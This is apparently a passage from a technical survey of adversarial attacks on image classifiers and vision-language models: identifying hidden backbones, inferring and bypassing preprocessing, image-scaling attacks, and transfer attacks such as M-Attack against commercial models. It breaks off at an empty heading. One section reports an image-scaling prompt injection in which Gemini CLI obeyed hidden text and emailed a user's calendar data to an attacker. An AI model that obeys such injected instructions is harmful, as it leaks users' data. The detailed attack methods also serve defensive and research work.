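Fu and colleagues measured how much a correct identification helps by copying the three services built on ResNet-50 (HF). They sent each service 50,000 ImageNet photographs and trained surrogates on the answers. The table shows the surrogates' fidelity, first when the service returned raw scores and then when it returned only labels.

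| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head on the correct encoder | 98.2%, 92.8% | 62.0%, 28.5% | 76.4%, 54.7% |
| New head on CLIP | 73.7%, 69.1% | 8.2%, 7.0% | 24.1%, 20.5% |
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 19.4%, 15.8% | 14.3%, 11.9% | 2.5%, 3.7% |

They describe the improvement over training from scratch as 2 to 20 times. Much of that comes from having any pre-trained encoder, since on CIFAR-10 and Food-101 the surrogate with the wrong encoder also did far better than the network trained from scratch. The first two rows give a fairer comparison. When the service returned raw scores, the correct encoder raised fidelity over the wrong one by 24 points on CIFAR-10 and by more than 50 on the other two tasks. CLIP is the stronger encoder in general, and services built on it were more accurate on all three tasks, so ResNet-50's advantage must come from its match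 with the target.

Chen and colleagues likewise found that surrogates with the same backbone as the target copied CIFAR-10 classifiers more faithfully when the attacker made at least 10,000 queries. Neither study tested whether adversarial examples computed on these surrogates transferred better to the classifiers.

### Services that answer in words

PEI needs a way to tell whether the service treats two images alike, and comparing labels is only one way to do this. Fu and colleagues also attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B, a public model that answers questions about images. They showed it each reference photograph together with a probe, asked it to rate their similarity from 0 to 1, and averaged the ratings from both orders of the two images. The right encoder, a version of CLIP for larger images, averaged 0.73 and had a $z$ of 1.88. The other six candidates averaged between 0.57 and 0.66. One of these,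 the same CLIP design for smaller images, averaged 0.61, so the probes could distinguish closely related encoders. With the right encoder removed, the highest $z$ was 1.52 and the method identified none of the remaining candidates.

Once they knew the encoder, Fu and colleagues made images that looked like harmless mosaics but caused LLaVA to output false medical information. LLaVA is a single test case, and the method assumes the service accepts two images at once and rates their similarity sensibly.

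An attacker may also be able to recognise such a model from its text and look up its encoder in the documentation. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies language models by the unusual one-word answers each tends to repeat. It tested 96 services and found that 92 matched the model they claimed to offer, while one of the other four used a substitute. *AdaptPrint* (2026) traced two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 to the original, and needed two queries to recognise the model behind a public chatbot.

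Clues that are easier to get are less reliable. Many services report how many tokens, or pieces of text, a user's input contains, and these counts depend on how the model splits up text. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) found the counts useful but not conclusive, because models in the same family can split text differently and some services don't pass the counts on.

### Hiding the backbone

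Returning only labels protects a service well against Oh and colleagues' metamodel but not against the two matching attacks, which use only labels. Operators can instead alter the probes. When Fu and colleagues compressed every incoming image as a JPEG on two CIFAR-10 services, the correct encoder's $z$ fell below 1.7 and PEI did not identify an encoder. The attack worked again after they enlarged the probes from 64×64 to 512×512 pixels before sending them. They think compression damages fine patterns less in larger images.

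Random changes may be harder to get around. When Chen and colleagues randomly cropped each image to 85% of its area and resized it, their attack identified 13 of 21 backbones instead of all 21, but the services' average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 72.3%. Their attacker knew the service's fixed preprocessing, which a real attacker may first have to work out.

The defence that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018, which retrains the model so that its features differ from the public backbone's, worked better. It reduced the attack to 7 correct identifications out of 21, where guessing would give 3, and average accuracy rose slightly to 79.1%. Computing the probes on earlier layers, which retraining might have changed less, lowered the correct identifications further, to 5.

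Fu and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, building a service on several encoders at once, since PEI assumes there is only one. A probe that matches under one encoder would usually not match under the others, so the combined features would not match either. An attacker who suspected a particular combination could add it as a candidate and match the features of all its encoders together, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of candidate encoders.

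## Preprocessing and normalisation in front of the model

An attacker who has identified the backbone still has to work out how the service preprocesses an image before it reaches the model. The service may crop, shrink or compress the image, or round its pixel values, and each step can erase part of a perturbation. (Training augmentation, which Musso and colleagues' attacker sometimes had to do without, affects the weights and not the incoming image.) *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) measures how much one such step hampers an attacker who ignores it, and how much the attacker regains by identifying it.

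Sitawarin and colleagues used query attacks that need no surrogate and use only the label the target returns. These attacks almost always find an adversarial example, so the useful measure is how close that example is to the original. They measured this as Euclidean distance, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 5,000 queries each. Against a bare ResNet-18, a standard attack reached a distance of 3.7. When the system resized each image before classifying it, the distance rose to 28.5. They therefore describe such attacks as up to seven times less effective against a whole system than against the model alone.

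### Changes that never reach the model

Most preprocessing discards information, so many different images look the same to the model. Nearest-neighbour resizing is the plainest case. To shrink an image from 1024×1024 to 224×224 pixels, it copies one pixel from each small neighbourhood and ignores the rest. The share of pixels it reads is

$$\frac{224^2}{1024^2} = \frac{50{,}176}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 4.8\%$$

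An attacker who doesn't know how the target resizes images adds random noise to the full 1024 × 1024 image and watches whether the label changes. About 95% of the noise falls on pixels that the 224 × 224 model never receives. If a perturbation is spread evenly over the image, 4.8% of its squared length survives the resizing, so its length shrinks to $\sqrt{0.048} \approx 0.22$ of the original. It has to be $1024/224 \approx 4.6$ times as long to have the same effect as a perturbation confined to the pixels the model receives.

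The measurements agree closely with this estimate. With well-chosen settings, the HopSkipJump attack reached a distance of 3.6 on the model without the resizer and 16.5 with it, a ratio of 4.6. Across all the attacks Sitawarin and colleagues tried, targeted and untargeted, the ratio was between 4.4 and 4.8. The figure of 28.5 comes from HopSkipJump with default settings, so a good part of the sevenfold loss was due to poor tuning.

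Euclidean distance also makes the loss look worse than it would to a person viewing the image. A distance of 3.6 on a 224×224 colour image and a distance of 16.5 on a 1024×1024 one both correspond to a typical change of about 2.4 levels out of 255 per pixel value. An attacker who ignores the resizer changes each pixel by about the same amount but changes 21 times as many pixels, while one who knows about it can leave 95% of the image untouched.

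Extra queries don't make up for not knowing the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues varied the query budget from 500 to 50,000 and found that the distance between the original and adversarial images levelled off after about 10,000 queries. Attacks that ignored the preprocessing never reached distances as small as those that accounted for it.

### Attacks that allow for the preprocessing

If the attacker knows the preprocessing steps, the simplest approach is to bypass them. Sitawarin and colleagues' Bypassing Attack shrinks or crops the image to the size the model expects before sending it to the service. The service then has nothing left to resize, so every change in a query reaches the model, and any existing query attack works as it would on the classifier alone. Once the attack has found a small adversarial image, the attacker computes the full-size image closest to the original that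 the service will turn into that small one. If the service crops images, the attacker only has to put the original border back.

The method requires a preprocessor that does not change an already processed image and that can output any pixel value. Cropping and resizing meet both conditions. Quantisation, which rounds pixel values to a limited number of levels, and JPEG compression do not meet the second.

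For these, the Biased-Gradient Attack keeps working on the full image but corrects the way it learns from queries. Attacks such as HopSkipJump estimate a gradient by trying $B$ random directions $u_b$ around the current image $x$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi\big(t(x+\alpha u_b)\big)\,u_b$$

Here $t$ is the preprocessor, $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step, and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the label is the one the attacker wants and $-1$ if it isn't. The formula uses the whole of $u_b$, although rounding or compression may have removed most of it before it reached the model. The Biased-Gradient Attack replaces $u_b$ with the direction from $t(x)$ to $t(x+\alpha u_b)$, which is the change the model received. This estimates the gradient at the model's input. The attacker then applies the chain rule through a smooth approximation of $t$ to estimate the gradient with respect to the original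 pixels.

The table gives average distances for untargeted HopSkipJump with the best settings found for each case. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Step in front of the ResNet-18 | Attacker ignores the step | Attacker allows for it | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | Bypassing |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | Bypassing |
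| Bilinear resizing, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | Bypassing |
| Bicubic resizing, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | Bypassing |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 | Biased-Gradient |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | Biased-Gradient |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 | Biased-Gradient |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | Biased-Gradient |

The informed attacker does as well against cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing as against the bare model. Bilinear resizing still requires a larger perturbation because each output pixel is a weighted average of four input pixels. If the weights are equal, the attacker has to change all four pixels by the amount the average needs to move, which doubles the Euclidean distance. With unequal weights, the attacker can concentrate the change on the pixel with the largest weight, so the actual increase is smaller.

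The JPEG results show that testing only with standard attacks can overstate a system's robustness. As the quality setting fell from 100 to 80 to 60, the distance for the uninformed attacker rose from 3.5 to 8.9 to 9.2, so heavier compression seemed to make the system safer. For the informed attacker, the distance fell from 2.8 to 2.3 to 1.5, well below the 3.6 needed against the bare model. Rounding may be the reason. With 4-bit quantisation, for example, neighbouring levels are 17/255 apart, and a tiny change can move a pixel value just short of a threshold by a whole level. Compression may also lower the classifier's confidence even before an attack.

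Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that getting the preprocessor right matters more than using a stronger attack, and write that even their least efficient informed attack beats every uninformed one. This holds for resizing from 1024 pixels but not for cropping, where informed Sign-OPT reached 5.8 and uninformed HopSkipJump 4.2 (lower is better). Knowing the preprocessor also helps less when the original image is smaller. For bilinear resizing from 256 to 224 pixels, the Bypassing Attack did worse than an attack that ignored the resizer (6.1 against 5.1), because it minimises the change to the resized image rather than to the full-size image the attacker submits. The Biased-Gradient Attack, which works on the full-size image, reached 3.4.

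Knowing the preprocessing helps less when a service runs several steps in a row, as real services usually do. In tests with the targeted attack QEBA, when nearest-neighbour resizing was the only step, knowing about it cut the distance from 90.5 to 19.4. For a chain of resizing, cropping and 8-bit quantisation, knowing the steps cut the distance only from 122.4 to 97.9. With JPEG compression in place of quantisation, the distance fell from 283.1 to 153.7. Compression and denoising by neural networks were also harder to allow for. Against one denoiser, the informed attack reached a distance of 10.5, compared with 24.4 for the uninformed one.

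An attacker with a surrogate can place the target's known preprocessing steps in front of the surrogate and run PGD through the whole chain.

### Identifying the steps by queries

The attacker in these experiments starts with only the service's labels and has to identify the preprocessing before accounting for it. Sitawarin and colleagues guess the preprocessing and check each guess, much as Fu and colleagues use probes to test a list of candidate backbones.

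The attacker first looks for two nearly identical images with different labels. They start with any two images that the service labels differently and repeatedly halve the difference until the images differ in only one pixel, by one level out of 255. This takes about 40 queries. The two images then lie right at a decision boundary, so almost any further change that reaches the model is likely to give them the same label.

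The attacker then picks a candidate, say bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alters both images in ways that this step would erase. The attacker searches for these alterations on their own computer, without querying the model. If the guess is right, the model receives the same inputs as before and both labels stay the same. If it's wrong, the alterations reach the model and probably change at least one label.

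A wrong guess can pass a trial by luck, so the attacker repeats the test with new alterations. If a wrong guess fails each trial with probability $p$, it passes $k$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^k$. Sitawarin and colleagues accept a guess when this probability falls to 1% or less, which takes seven trials at $p = 0.5$ and two at $p = 0.9$.

Each experiment tested the method on ten randomly chosen ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, whose published settings made it possible to check the results.

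| What the attacker has to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Any resizing to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |
| Any centre crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70 |
| Resizing, from a list of common settings | 49 |

Crops take few queries to identify because the attacker can use binary search. A guessed crop that is too large never changes the labels, while one that is too small usually does. Binary search doesn't work for resizing, so the attacker has to try the sizes one at a time. The number of queries this took varied widely (standard deviation 543) but fell to about 49 when the attacker considered only seven common sizes and two common methods. The paper gives no query count for quantisation.

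Even 632 queries are only an eighth of what the attack then uses on a single image, and the attacker has to identify the preprocessing steps only once per service. If the service applies several steps in a row, the attacker identifies them one at a time, treating the others as part of the model.

The method requires the service to process the same image the same way every time. If the service crops at random or adds noise, the labels of two images at the decision boundary will change whatever the attacker does. Sitawarin and colleagues mention earlier findings that a little random noise on the input impedes all the label-only attacks then in use. This protection is weaker than it sounds, because attackers got past Guo and colleagues' random transformations by averaging over the randomness.

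#### The cost of a wrong guess

Sitawarin and colleagues tested uninformed attacks, which in effect assume that there is no preprocessor. These attacks need larger perturbations than informed ones, but their images still fool the target because every query passes through the real system. The study did not test an attack built for the wrong preprocessor, so the uninformed attacks are its closest measurement of what happens when an attacker guesses wrong.

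An attacker who guesses the preprocessing wrong may produce an image that doesn't work at all. Suppose the attacker prepares a 1024×1024 image for nearest-neighbour resizing to 224 pixels, but the service resizes to 256. The service then reads only two of every seven changed pixels in each direction, or $(2/7)^2 \approx 8\%$ over the whole image, so the model receives hardly any of the perturbation. An unnoticed centre crop had a similar effect on the adversarial images for SHIELD. The mistake matters most to an attacker who gets a single attempt, because one who can test the finished image needs only one query to discover the failure.

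### Input normalisation

The last fixed step before the network is different in kind because it discards nothing. For each colour channel, input normalisation turns a pixel value $x$ into

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

with a fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Anyone who knows the two constants can reverse it exactly. Attackers who only send queries can ignore it, and in Sitawarin and colleagues' notation it belongs to the classifier. It matters to attackers who compute gradients on a model of their own.

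By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixel is the gradient with respect to the normalised value, divided by $\sigma$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Since $\sigma$ is positive, dividing the gradient by it never changes a sign. PGD with a per-pixel budget uses only the signs, so an attacker who omits the factor $1/\sigma$ takes exactly the same steps. With a Euclidean budget, the relative size of the three channels also matters, but the usual constants for ImageNet models (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225) are so similar that omitting the factor barely changes the direction.

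Wrong constants do their damage earlier, when the attacker feeds the image into the network. With guesses $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ in place of the right values, the network receives $(x-\hat\mu)/\hat\sigma$. That is what it would have received, with the right constants, for a different picture:

$$\tilde{x} = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\hat\sigma}\,(x-\hat\mu)$$

The ratio $\sigma/\hat\sigma$ changes the contrast, and an error in $\mu$ shifts the brightness. The usual ImageNet mean and standard deviation for the red channel are 0.485 and 0.229. If the attacker uses 0.5 for both, a bright pixel of 0.8 reaches the network as if it were 0.62 and a dark one of 0.2 as if it were 0.35, so the surrogate computes the gradient for a washed-out version of the photograph. Unlike a linear model's gradient, a deep network's changes from point to point, so some of the signs will be wrong, and PGD repeats the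 error at every step. The number of wrong signs depends on how robust the network is to changes in brightness and contrast.

A second trap is the perturbation budget. Many programs run PGD on normalised values, and there the limit has to be $\epsilon/\sigma$. The mean drops out, because it shifts the original and the altered image equally. For the common budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, this gives

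$$\frac{8/255}{0.229} \approx 0.137 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8/255}{0.5} \approx 0.063$$

An attacker who uses a limit of 0.137 on a model whose $\sigma$ is 0.5 allows changes of about 17 levels out of 255, more than twice the intended 8. A limit of 0.063 on a model whose $\sigma$ is 0.229 allows less than 4 levels. Applying 0.031 directly to that model's normalised values allows less than 2 levels, and the attacker may wrongly conclude that the target is robust. Normalisation also shifts the values for black and white, from 0 and 1 to about −2.1 and 2.2 for the red channel in the ImageNet case.

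Programmers can avoid these problems by making normalisation the first layer of the network and perturbing ordinary pixel values. The attacker then needs the normalisation constants that match the surrogate's weights, and these may differ from the target's constants. A surrogate trained from scratch can use any constants, as long as the attacker keeps the same ones during the attack. The target's constants matter when the attacker borrows the target's backbone, because its weights work properly only on inputs scaled as they were in training. If the backbone is public, these constants are among the easiest missing details to find.

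### Batch normalisation

Despite its name, batch normalisation has little to do with the step just described. It is a layer inside the network, usually one of many, that rescales the features $h$ passing through it:

$$h' = \gamma\,\frac{h-m}{\sqrt{v+c}} + \beta$$

During training, $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the feature over the current batch of images. At inference, the layer instead uses running averages of both collected during training. The network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

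A mismatch in the running averages is harder to notice than one in the input constants. These averages, which Chen and colleagues suspected had spoiled their fingerprints, can change during fine-tuning even if the operator freezes the weights. An attacker who downloads the public backbone may then have the right weights but outdated averages. An attacker can also cause a mismatch by leaving the surrogate in training mode, which makes its output for one image depend on the other images in the batch.

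Batch normalisation also affects how useful a surrogate is when nothing is mismatched. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) compares attacks generated from the same architectures trained with and without batch normalisation. The table gives the success rates of a basic iterative attack on four other ImageNet networks.

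| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | MobileNetV2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | 80.1% | 86.2% | 73.4% | 34.2% |
| ResNet-50 without | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.4% | 72.1% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 49.5% | 32.3% | 58.8% | 20.1% |
| VGG-19 without | 65.7% | 48.1% | 77.6% | 32.1% |

Leaving out the batch normalisation layers improved the attacks in every case, and did the same for three stronger attacks and on CIFAR-10. It also made the surrogates less accurate, so this is another case in which the less accurate surrogate produced the better attacks. The ResNet-50 classified 71.6% of ordinary photographs correctly without the layers and 76.5% with them.

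Benz and colleagues explain the result by the features a network learns. Some features, such as the overall shape of an animal, stay informative after a small perturbation. Others predict the label well on ordinary images but are so fragile that a tiny change reverses them. Attacks on the sturdier features transfer better, and batch normalisation seems to shift a network towards the fragile ones. To test this, Benz and colleagues built a training set in which only fragile features were informative. A ResNet-18 without batch normalisation never did better than random guessing on it, while one with batch normalisation began to learn after about 25 passes through the data.

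They also compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly altered copy, and found the two less alike in networks with batch normalisation. This similarity is close to the smoothness that Zhang and colleagues later found to help transfer, so the later work separately supports the result. It remains unclear whether the features or the smoothness explain the result, since the two tend to occur together. Layer, instance and group normalisation, which rescale features without using the batch, likewise made networks easier to attack directly. In networks trained only on adversarial examples, batch normalisation made no difference to robustness or to the similarity of the gradients.

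An attacker can't simply delete the layers from a downloaded backbone, because the other weights depend on them. The finding is useful to an attacker who trains a surrogate from scratch without knowing the target's weights. Benz and colleagues found that stopping the training early also helps this attacker and takes less computation. Transfer rose steeply in the first rounds of training and then declined slowly, which they attribute to the network learning the robust features first.

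### Showing the model a different picture

The attacks described so far use knowledge of the resizer to hide a small perturbation more efficiently. A cruder attack uses the same knowledge to replace the model's input entirely. If the resizer reads only a twentieth of the pixels, the attacker needs to control only those, and the rest can show a person a different image.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced this image-scaling attack. One of its images looks like a sheep at full size and like a wolf after resizing. Baidu's image classification service labelled a similar picture "Grey Wolf" with 94% confidence. The classifier makes no mistake, because the resized picture it receives is of a wolf. Adversarial training therefore doesn't help, and the attacker doesn't need a surrogate or the model's weights, architecture or training data.

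The attacker does need to know the resizing method and the output size. Xiao and colleagues found that the default methods of three widely used machine-learning frameworks (Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch) were all vulnerable. For cloud services that don't disclose their method, they tested 600 combinations of size, software library and algorithm using 150 images, each covering four combinations. They then prepared 935 images from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, so that each would turn into a picture of a sheep when resized. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent's services gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every image. The results on Microsoft's Azure were less clear.

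#### Why resizing is vulnerable

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to how resizing methods sample an image. A method computes each output pixel as a weighted average of the pixels in a small window on the large image, then moves the window by a step equal to the scaling ratio. If the step is wider than the window, the pixels between windows don't affect the output.

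In the example of scaling from 1024 to 224 pixels, the step is about 4.6 pixels. A nearest-neighbour window covers one pixel in each direction. A bilinear window covers at most two, so it uses no more than 19% of the image. A bicubic window covers four and uses up to about 77%, but the pixels near its centre are weighted far more heavily than those at the edge. The larger the original image, the sparser the influential pixels become and the easier it is to hide a second picture in them.

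This is deliberate aliasing, the effect that makes a finely striped shirt shimmer on television. Widely spaced samples can't distinguish a coarse pattern from a fine one that matches it at the sampled points. Resizing methods are supposed to prevent this by smoothing the image, but methods that use a fixed-width window don't smooth it enough when the reduction is large.

One defence is therefore to use a resizer that gives every pixel a similar weight. An attacker can still control the output, but only by changing so much of the image that a person will notice. Quiring and colleagues found that some existing resizing methods already give moderate protection. For the others, they designed a filter that cleans only the pixels the resizer will use and leaves the rest unchanged. They report that it stops every variant of the attack, including attacks by people who know about the filter. This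 claim is more credible than it would be for most defences against adversarial examples, because a resizer, unlike a neural network, is a short, fully known calculation.

*Decamouflage* (2020), a rival proposal, argues that the protective measures are incompatible with existing scaling algorithms and that reconstructing the affected pixels lowers image quality. It recommends detecting manipulated images instead. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) compared detection methods across the major machine-learning platforms. They report that an operator can reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker tries to evade detection. Their methods also did well when the attacker had altered only a small part of the image.

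*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) combines scaling attacks with ordinary adversarial examples, treating the resizer and the model as one system with two weak points. Sitawarin and colleagues used this method as a baseline and found it nearly as good as their own for untargeted attacks behind nearest-neighbour resizing (3.9 against 3.7, where the uninformed attack needed 16.5). It helped much less for targeted attacks with HopSkipJump, reaching 112.6, compared with 153.4 for the uninformed attack and about 33 for the Bypassing Attack.

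#### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

The problem remains even though newer models accept images of many sizes, because the software around a model often still shrinks large uploads. In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes pictures that look harmless at full size but display written instructions once the system has shrunk them. An assistant that processes such a picture can read the text and act on it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in its input as if it were an instruction from the user.

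In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which followed the hidden text and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. It did not ask the user first because the researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, with a default configuration that approves every action automatically. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio still displayed the full-size picture, so the user could not see what the model had received.

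Before each attack, the Trail of Bits researchers had to find out how the system shrank images. They submitted test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which each resizing method distorts in its own way. Knowing the method's name wasn't enough, because software libraries implement bilinear and bicubic resizing differently, and an image made for one library may fail on another. The researchers reported demonstrations but no success rates, so their results show that the weakness is widespread but not how reliably an attacker could exploit it.

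Their advice to operators differs from Quiring and colleagues'. They would rather have systems refuse images above a certain size than shrink them, and where a system has to alter an image, show the user the version that the model receives. They consider it unsafe to look for the least vulnerable resizing method instead, because attacks aren't limited to the three common methods. Refusing to resize would also remove the uninformed attacker's handicap in Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments, but this is a small loss, since an attacker can overcome that handicap with about 50 queries.

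Trail of Bits' main recommendation for assistants is that text in an image should never be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. A better resizer stops an attacker from hiding instructions in the full-size image, but a user who doesn't look closely may also miss instructions that are plainly visible.

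## Vision-language models with a known image encoder

Vision-language models take an image and a text instruction and answer in words. Many of them contain an image encoder that anyone can download. An adversarial example can make such a model misdescribe the image, whereas the AI assistants that Trail of Bits attacked correctly read the text hidden in their pictures.

A typical model has three main parts:

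image → image encoder → connector → language model → answer

The encoder turns the image into features, and the connector converts these into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes them together with the instruction. LLaVA, for example, joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna (*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, 2026). According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large vision-language models rely on CLIP in this way. An attacker can often look up which encoder a model uses, or infer it from the model's answers, as Fu and colleagues did with LLaVA.

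The language model receives only the image encoder's features, never the pixels. As with classifiers built on a public backbone, an attacker can therefore alter a photograph until its features resemble those of another picture, without knowing the rest of the system. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacking only the encoder also takes much less memory and time, because the attacker doesn't have to compute gradients through the whole model.

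### AttackVLM: feature matching followed by queries

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttackVLM, an early attack of this kind. The attacker chooses a sentence for the model to give as its description of the image and uses public encoders such as CLIP as surrogates.

The attacker can match the altered image's features to the CLIP text encoder's features for the sentence, or have an image generator draw the sentence and match the features of that drawing. On the CLIP surrogate, matching the text gave a much higher similarity to the sentence (0.570, against 0.302 for matching the drawing), but matching the drawing worked at least slightly better on all six target models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that text matching overfits the surrogate. The size of the difference is uncertain for BLIP and BLIP-2 because the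 paper prints identical text-matching scores for both, which is probably an error.

In the second stage, the attacker sends the target slightly altered copies of the image and measures how close each answer is to the chosen sentence. The attacker uses the differences in closeness to estimate a gradient, as in the query attacks on classifiers. Eight steps with 100 random directions each take about 800 queries per image.

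Zhao and colleagues used CLIP's text encoders to score how similar the answers were to the chosen sentence. Answers for unaltered photographs scored 0.39 to 0.46. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, feature matching alone raised the score on MiniGPT-4 from 0.417 to 0.522, but on LLaVA only from 0.388 to 0.400. Adding queries raised these scores to 0.614 and 0.542. These averages don't measure how often the attack produced the intended description.

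The queries seem to benefit from a good starting point, as in Suya and colleagues' hybrid attack. InstructTA, which introduced a later attack, tested the query stage on its own and found that it did hardly better than sending unaltered photographs.

### InstructTA: guessing the user's instruction

*InstructTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) assumes a gray-box attacker who knows the target's image encoder and general purpose, but not its language model or the instruction that will accompany the image. The instruction matters because some connectors select features based on it.

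The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a target text $y_t$ and has Stable Diffusion draw it, which gives a target image $x_t$.
2. GPT-4 guesses an instruction to which $y_t$ would be a sensible answer, then rephrases it nine times.
3. The attacker builds a surrogate $M$ from the encoder and a public Q-Former, a connector that picks out image features relevant to an instruction.
4. The attacker runs 100 steps of PGD on the image, drawing two of the ten instructions at random for each step.

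The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\big\|M(x',p_i)-M(x_t,p_j)\big\|_2^2\;-\;f(x')\cdot g(y_t)$$

The first term brings the surrogate's features for the altered image $x'$ close to those for the target image, under instructions $p_i$ and $p_j$. The second term is AttackVLM's text matching, which uses an image encoder $f$ and its text encoder $g$.

The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at a limit of 8/255. GPT-4 judged whether the answer and the target text described the same things. "Plain matching" is the better of AttackVLM's two feature-matching methods, run on the target's own encoder.

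| Target | Encoder in the surrogate $M$ | Plain matching | InstructTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Same as the target's | 41.4% | 51.9% |
| InstructBLIP | Same | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Same | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| CogVLM | Different | 7.1% | 10.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Different | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Otter | Different | 1.8% | 3.7% |

For the last three targets, only the text-matching term used the correct encoder, but that can't be the main reason for the low rates, because plain matching used the correct encoder throughout and did even worse. Knowing the encoder was evidently far from enough to control LLaVA's answers. One possible reason is that LLaVA's language model receives features for many small patches of the image, while plain matching aligns only one summary of the whole image.

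The rates also differ widely among the first three targets, although these share an encoder. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 also share a Q-Former and differ in their language models. Part of the gap may come from the judging. The answers from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 were closer to the target text than BLIP-2's by CLIP's text similarity, yet GPT-4 accepted far fewer of them. The study also didn't measure how often a model's description of the target image would pass, so the highest achievable rate is unknown. In one failure, the text described two giraffes with a man and a woman, but Stable Diffusion drew three giraffes and one man.

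Wang and colleagues tested whether the attack survives a different instruction by shuffling the real instructions among the images. Success on BLIP-2 rose from 51.9% to 56.1%. However, all eleven instructions were requests for a general description or interpretation of the picture, so the test provides little evidence about specific questions, such as how many people are in it.

The guessed instructions contributed less than the method's name suggests. With text matching, the attack's success rate on BLIP-2 was 50.4% with one guessed instruction and 51.9% with ten. Without text matching, using ten instructions instead of one raised success from 32.4% to 47.2%. Text matching and rephrasing therefore largely substitute for each other. Instruction-guided features with neither did worse than plain matching.

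### M-Attack: matching crops

The commercial models in the next experiments have undisclosed encoders, so the attacker doesn't know the one thing that InstructTA assumes and must rely on public encoders being similar enough to the hidden one. The attacks are black-box by this measure, but they show how much an attacker can do without identifying the encoder.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack, which computes each image on three CLIP encoders at once. At every step, the attacker takes a random crop of the altered image, enlarges it to full size and moves its features towards those of the target image $x_t$:

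$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\Big(f_j\big(C(x+\delta)\big),\,f_j(x_t)\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f_j$ are the encoders and $C$ is the crop, which changes at every step and covers between half and all of the image. The attacker takes 300 steps and limits the perturbation to 16/255.

Li and colleagues developed the method after examining failed attacks. The perturbations looked almost like uniform noise, and about a fifth of the models' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". If the attacker optimises only the whole image, the perturbation can match the target on the surrogates through a pattern that works only when the encoder processes the entire picture. With random crops, many parts of the picture have to resemble the target on their own. The crops also overlap. A square crop with half the image's area has sides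 71% as long as the original's, so it always includes the centre, where recognisable details build up.

Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the target models. Cropping the target image as well made little difference. Crops covering only 10 to 40% of the image reduced success on GPT-4o from 95% to 57% and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 26% to zero. Rotating or shifting the image instead of cropping it worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. Using one encoder instead of three lowered success by about 40%.

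On 100 images with the standard settings, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against o1, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models that reason at length before answering were about as vulnerable as the others. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because these models reason only in text, after the encoder has misread the image.

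*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found that two heavily overlapping crops can have gradients almost at right angles, so a step that helps one crop may do nothing for the other. The paper's M-Attack-V2 looks for gradients that are consistent across crops, carries over patch-level signals that recur from step to step, and uses surrogates with different patch sizes.

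### Results on current models

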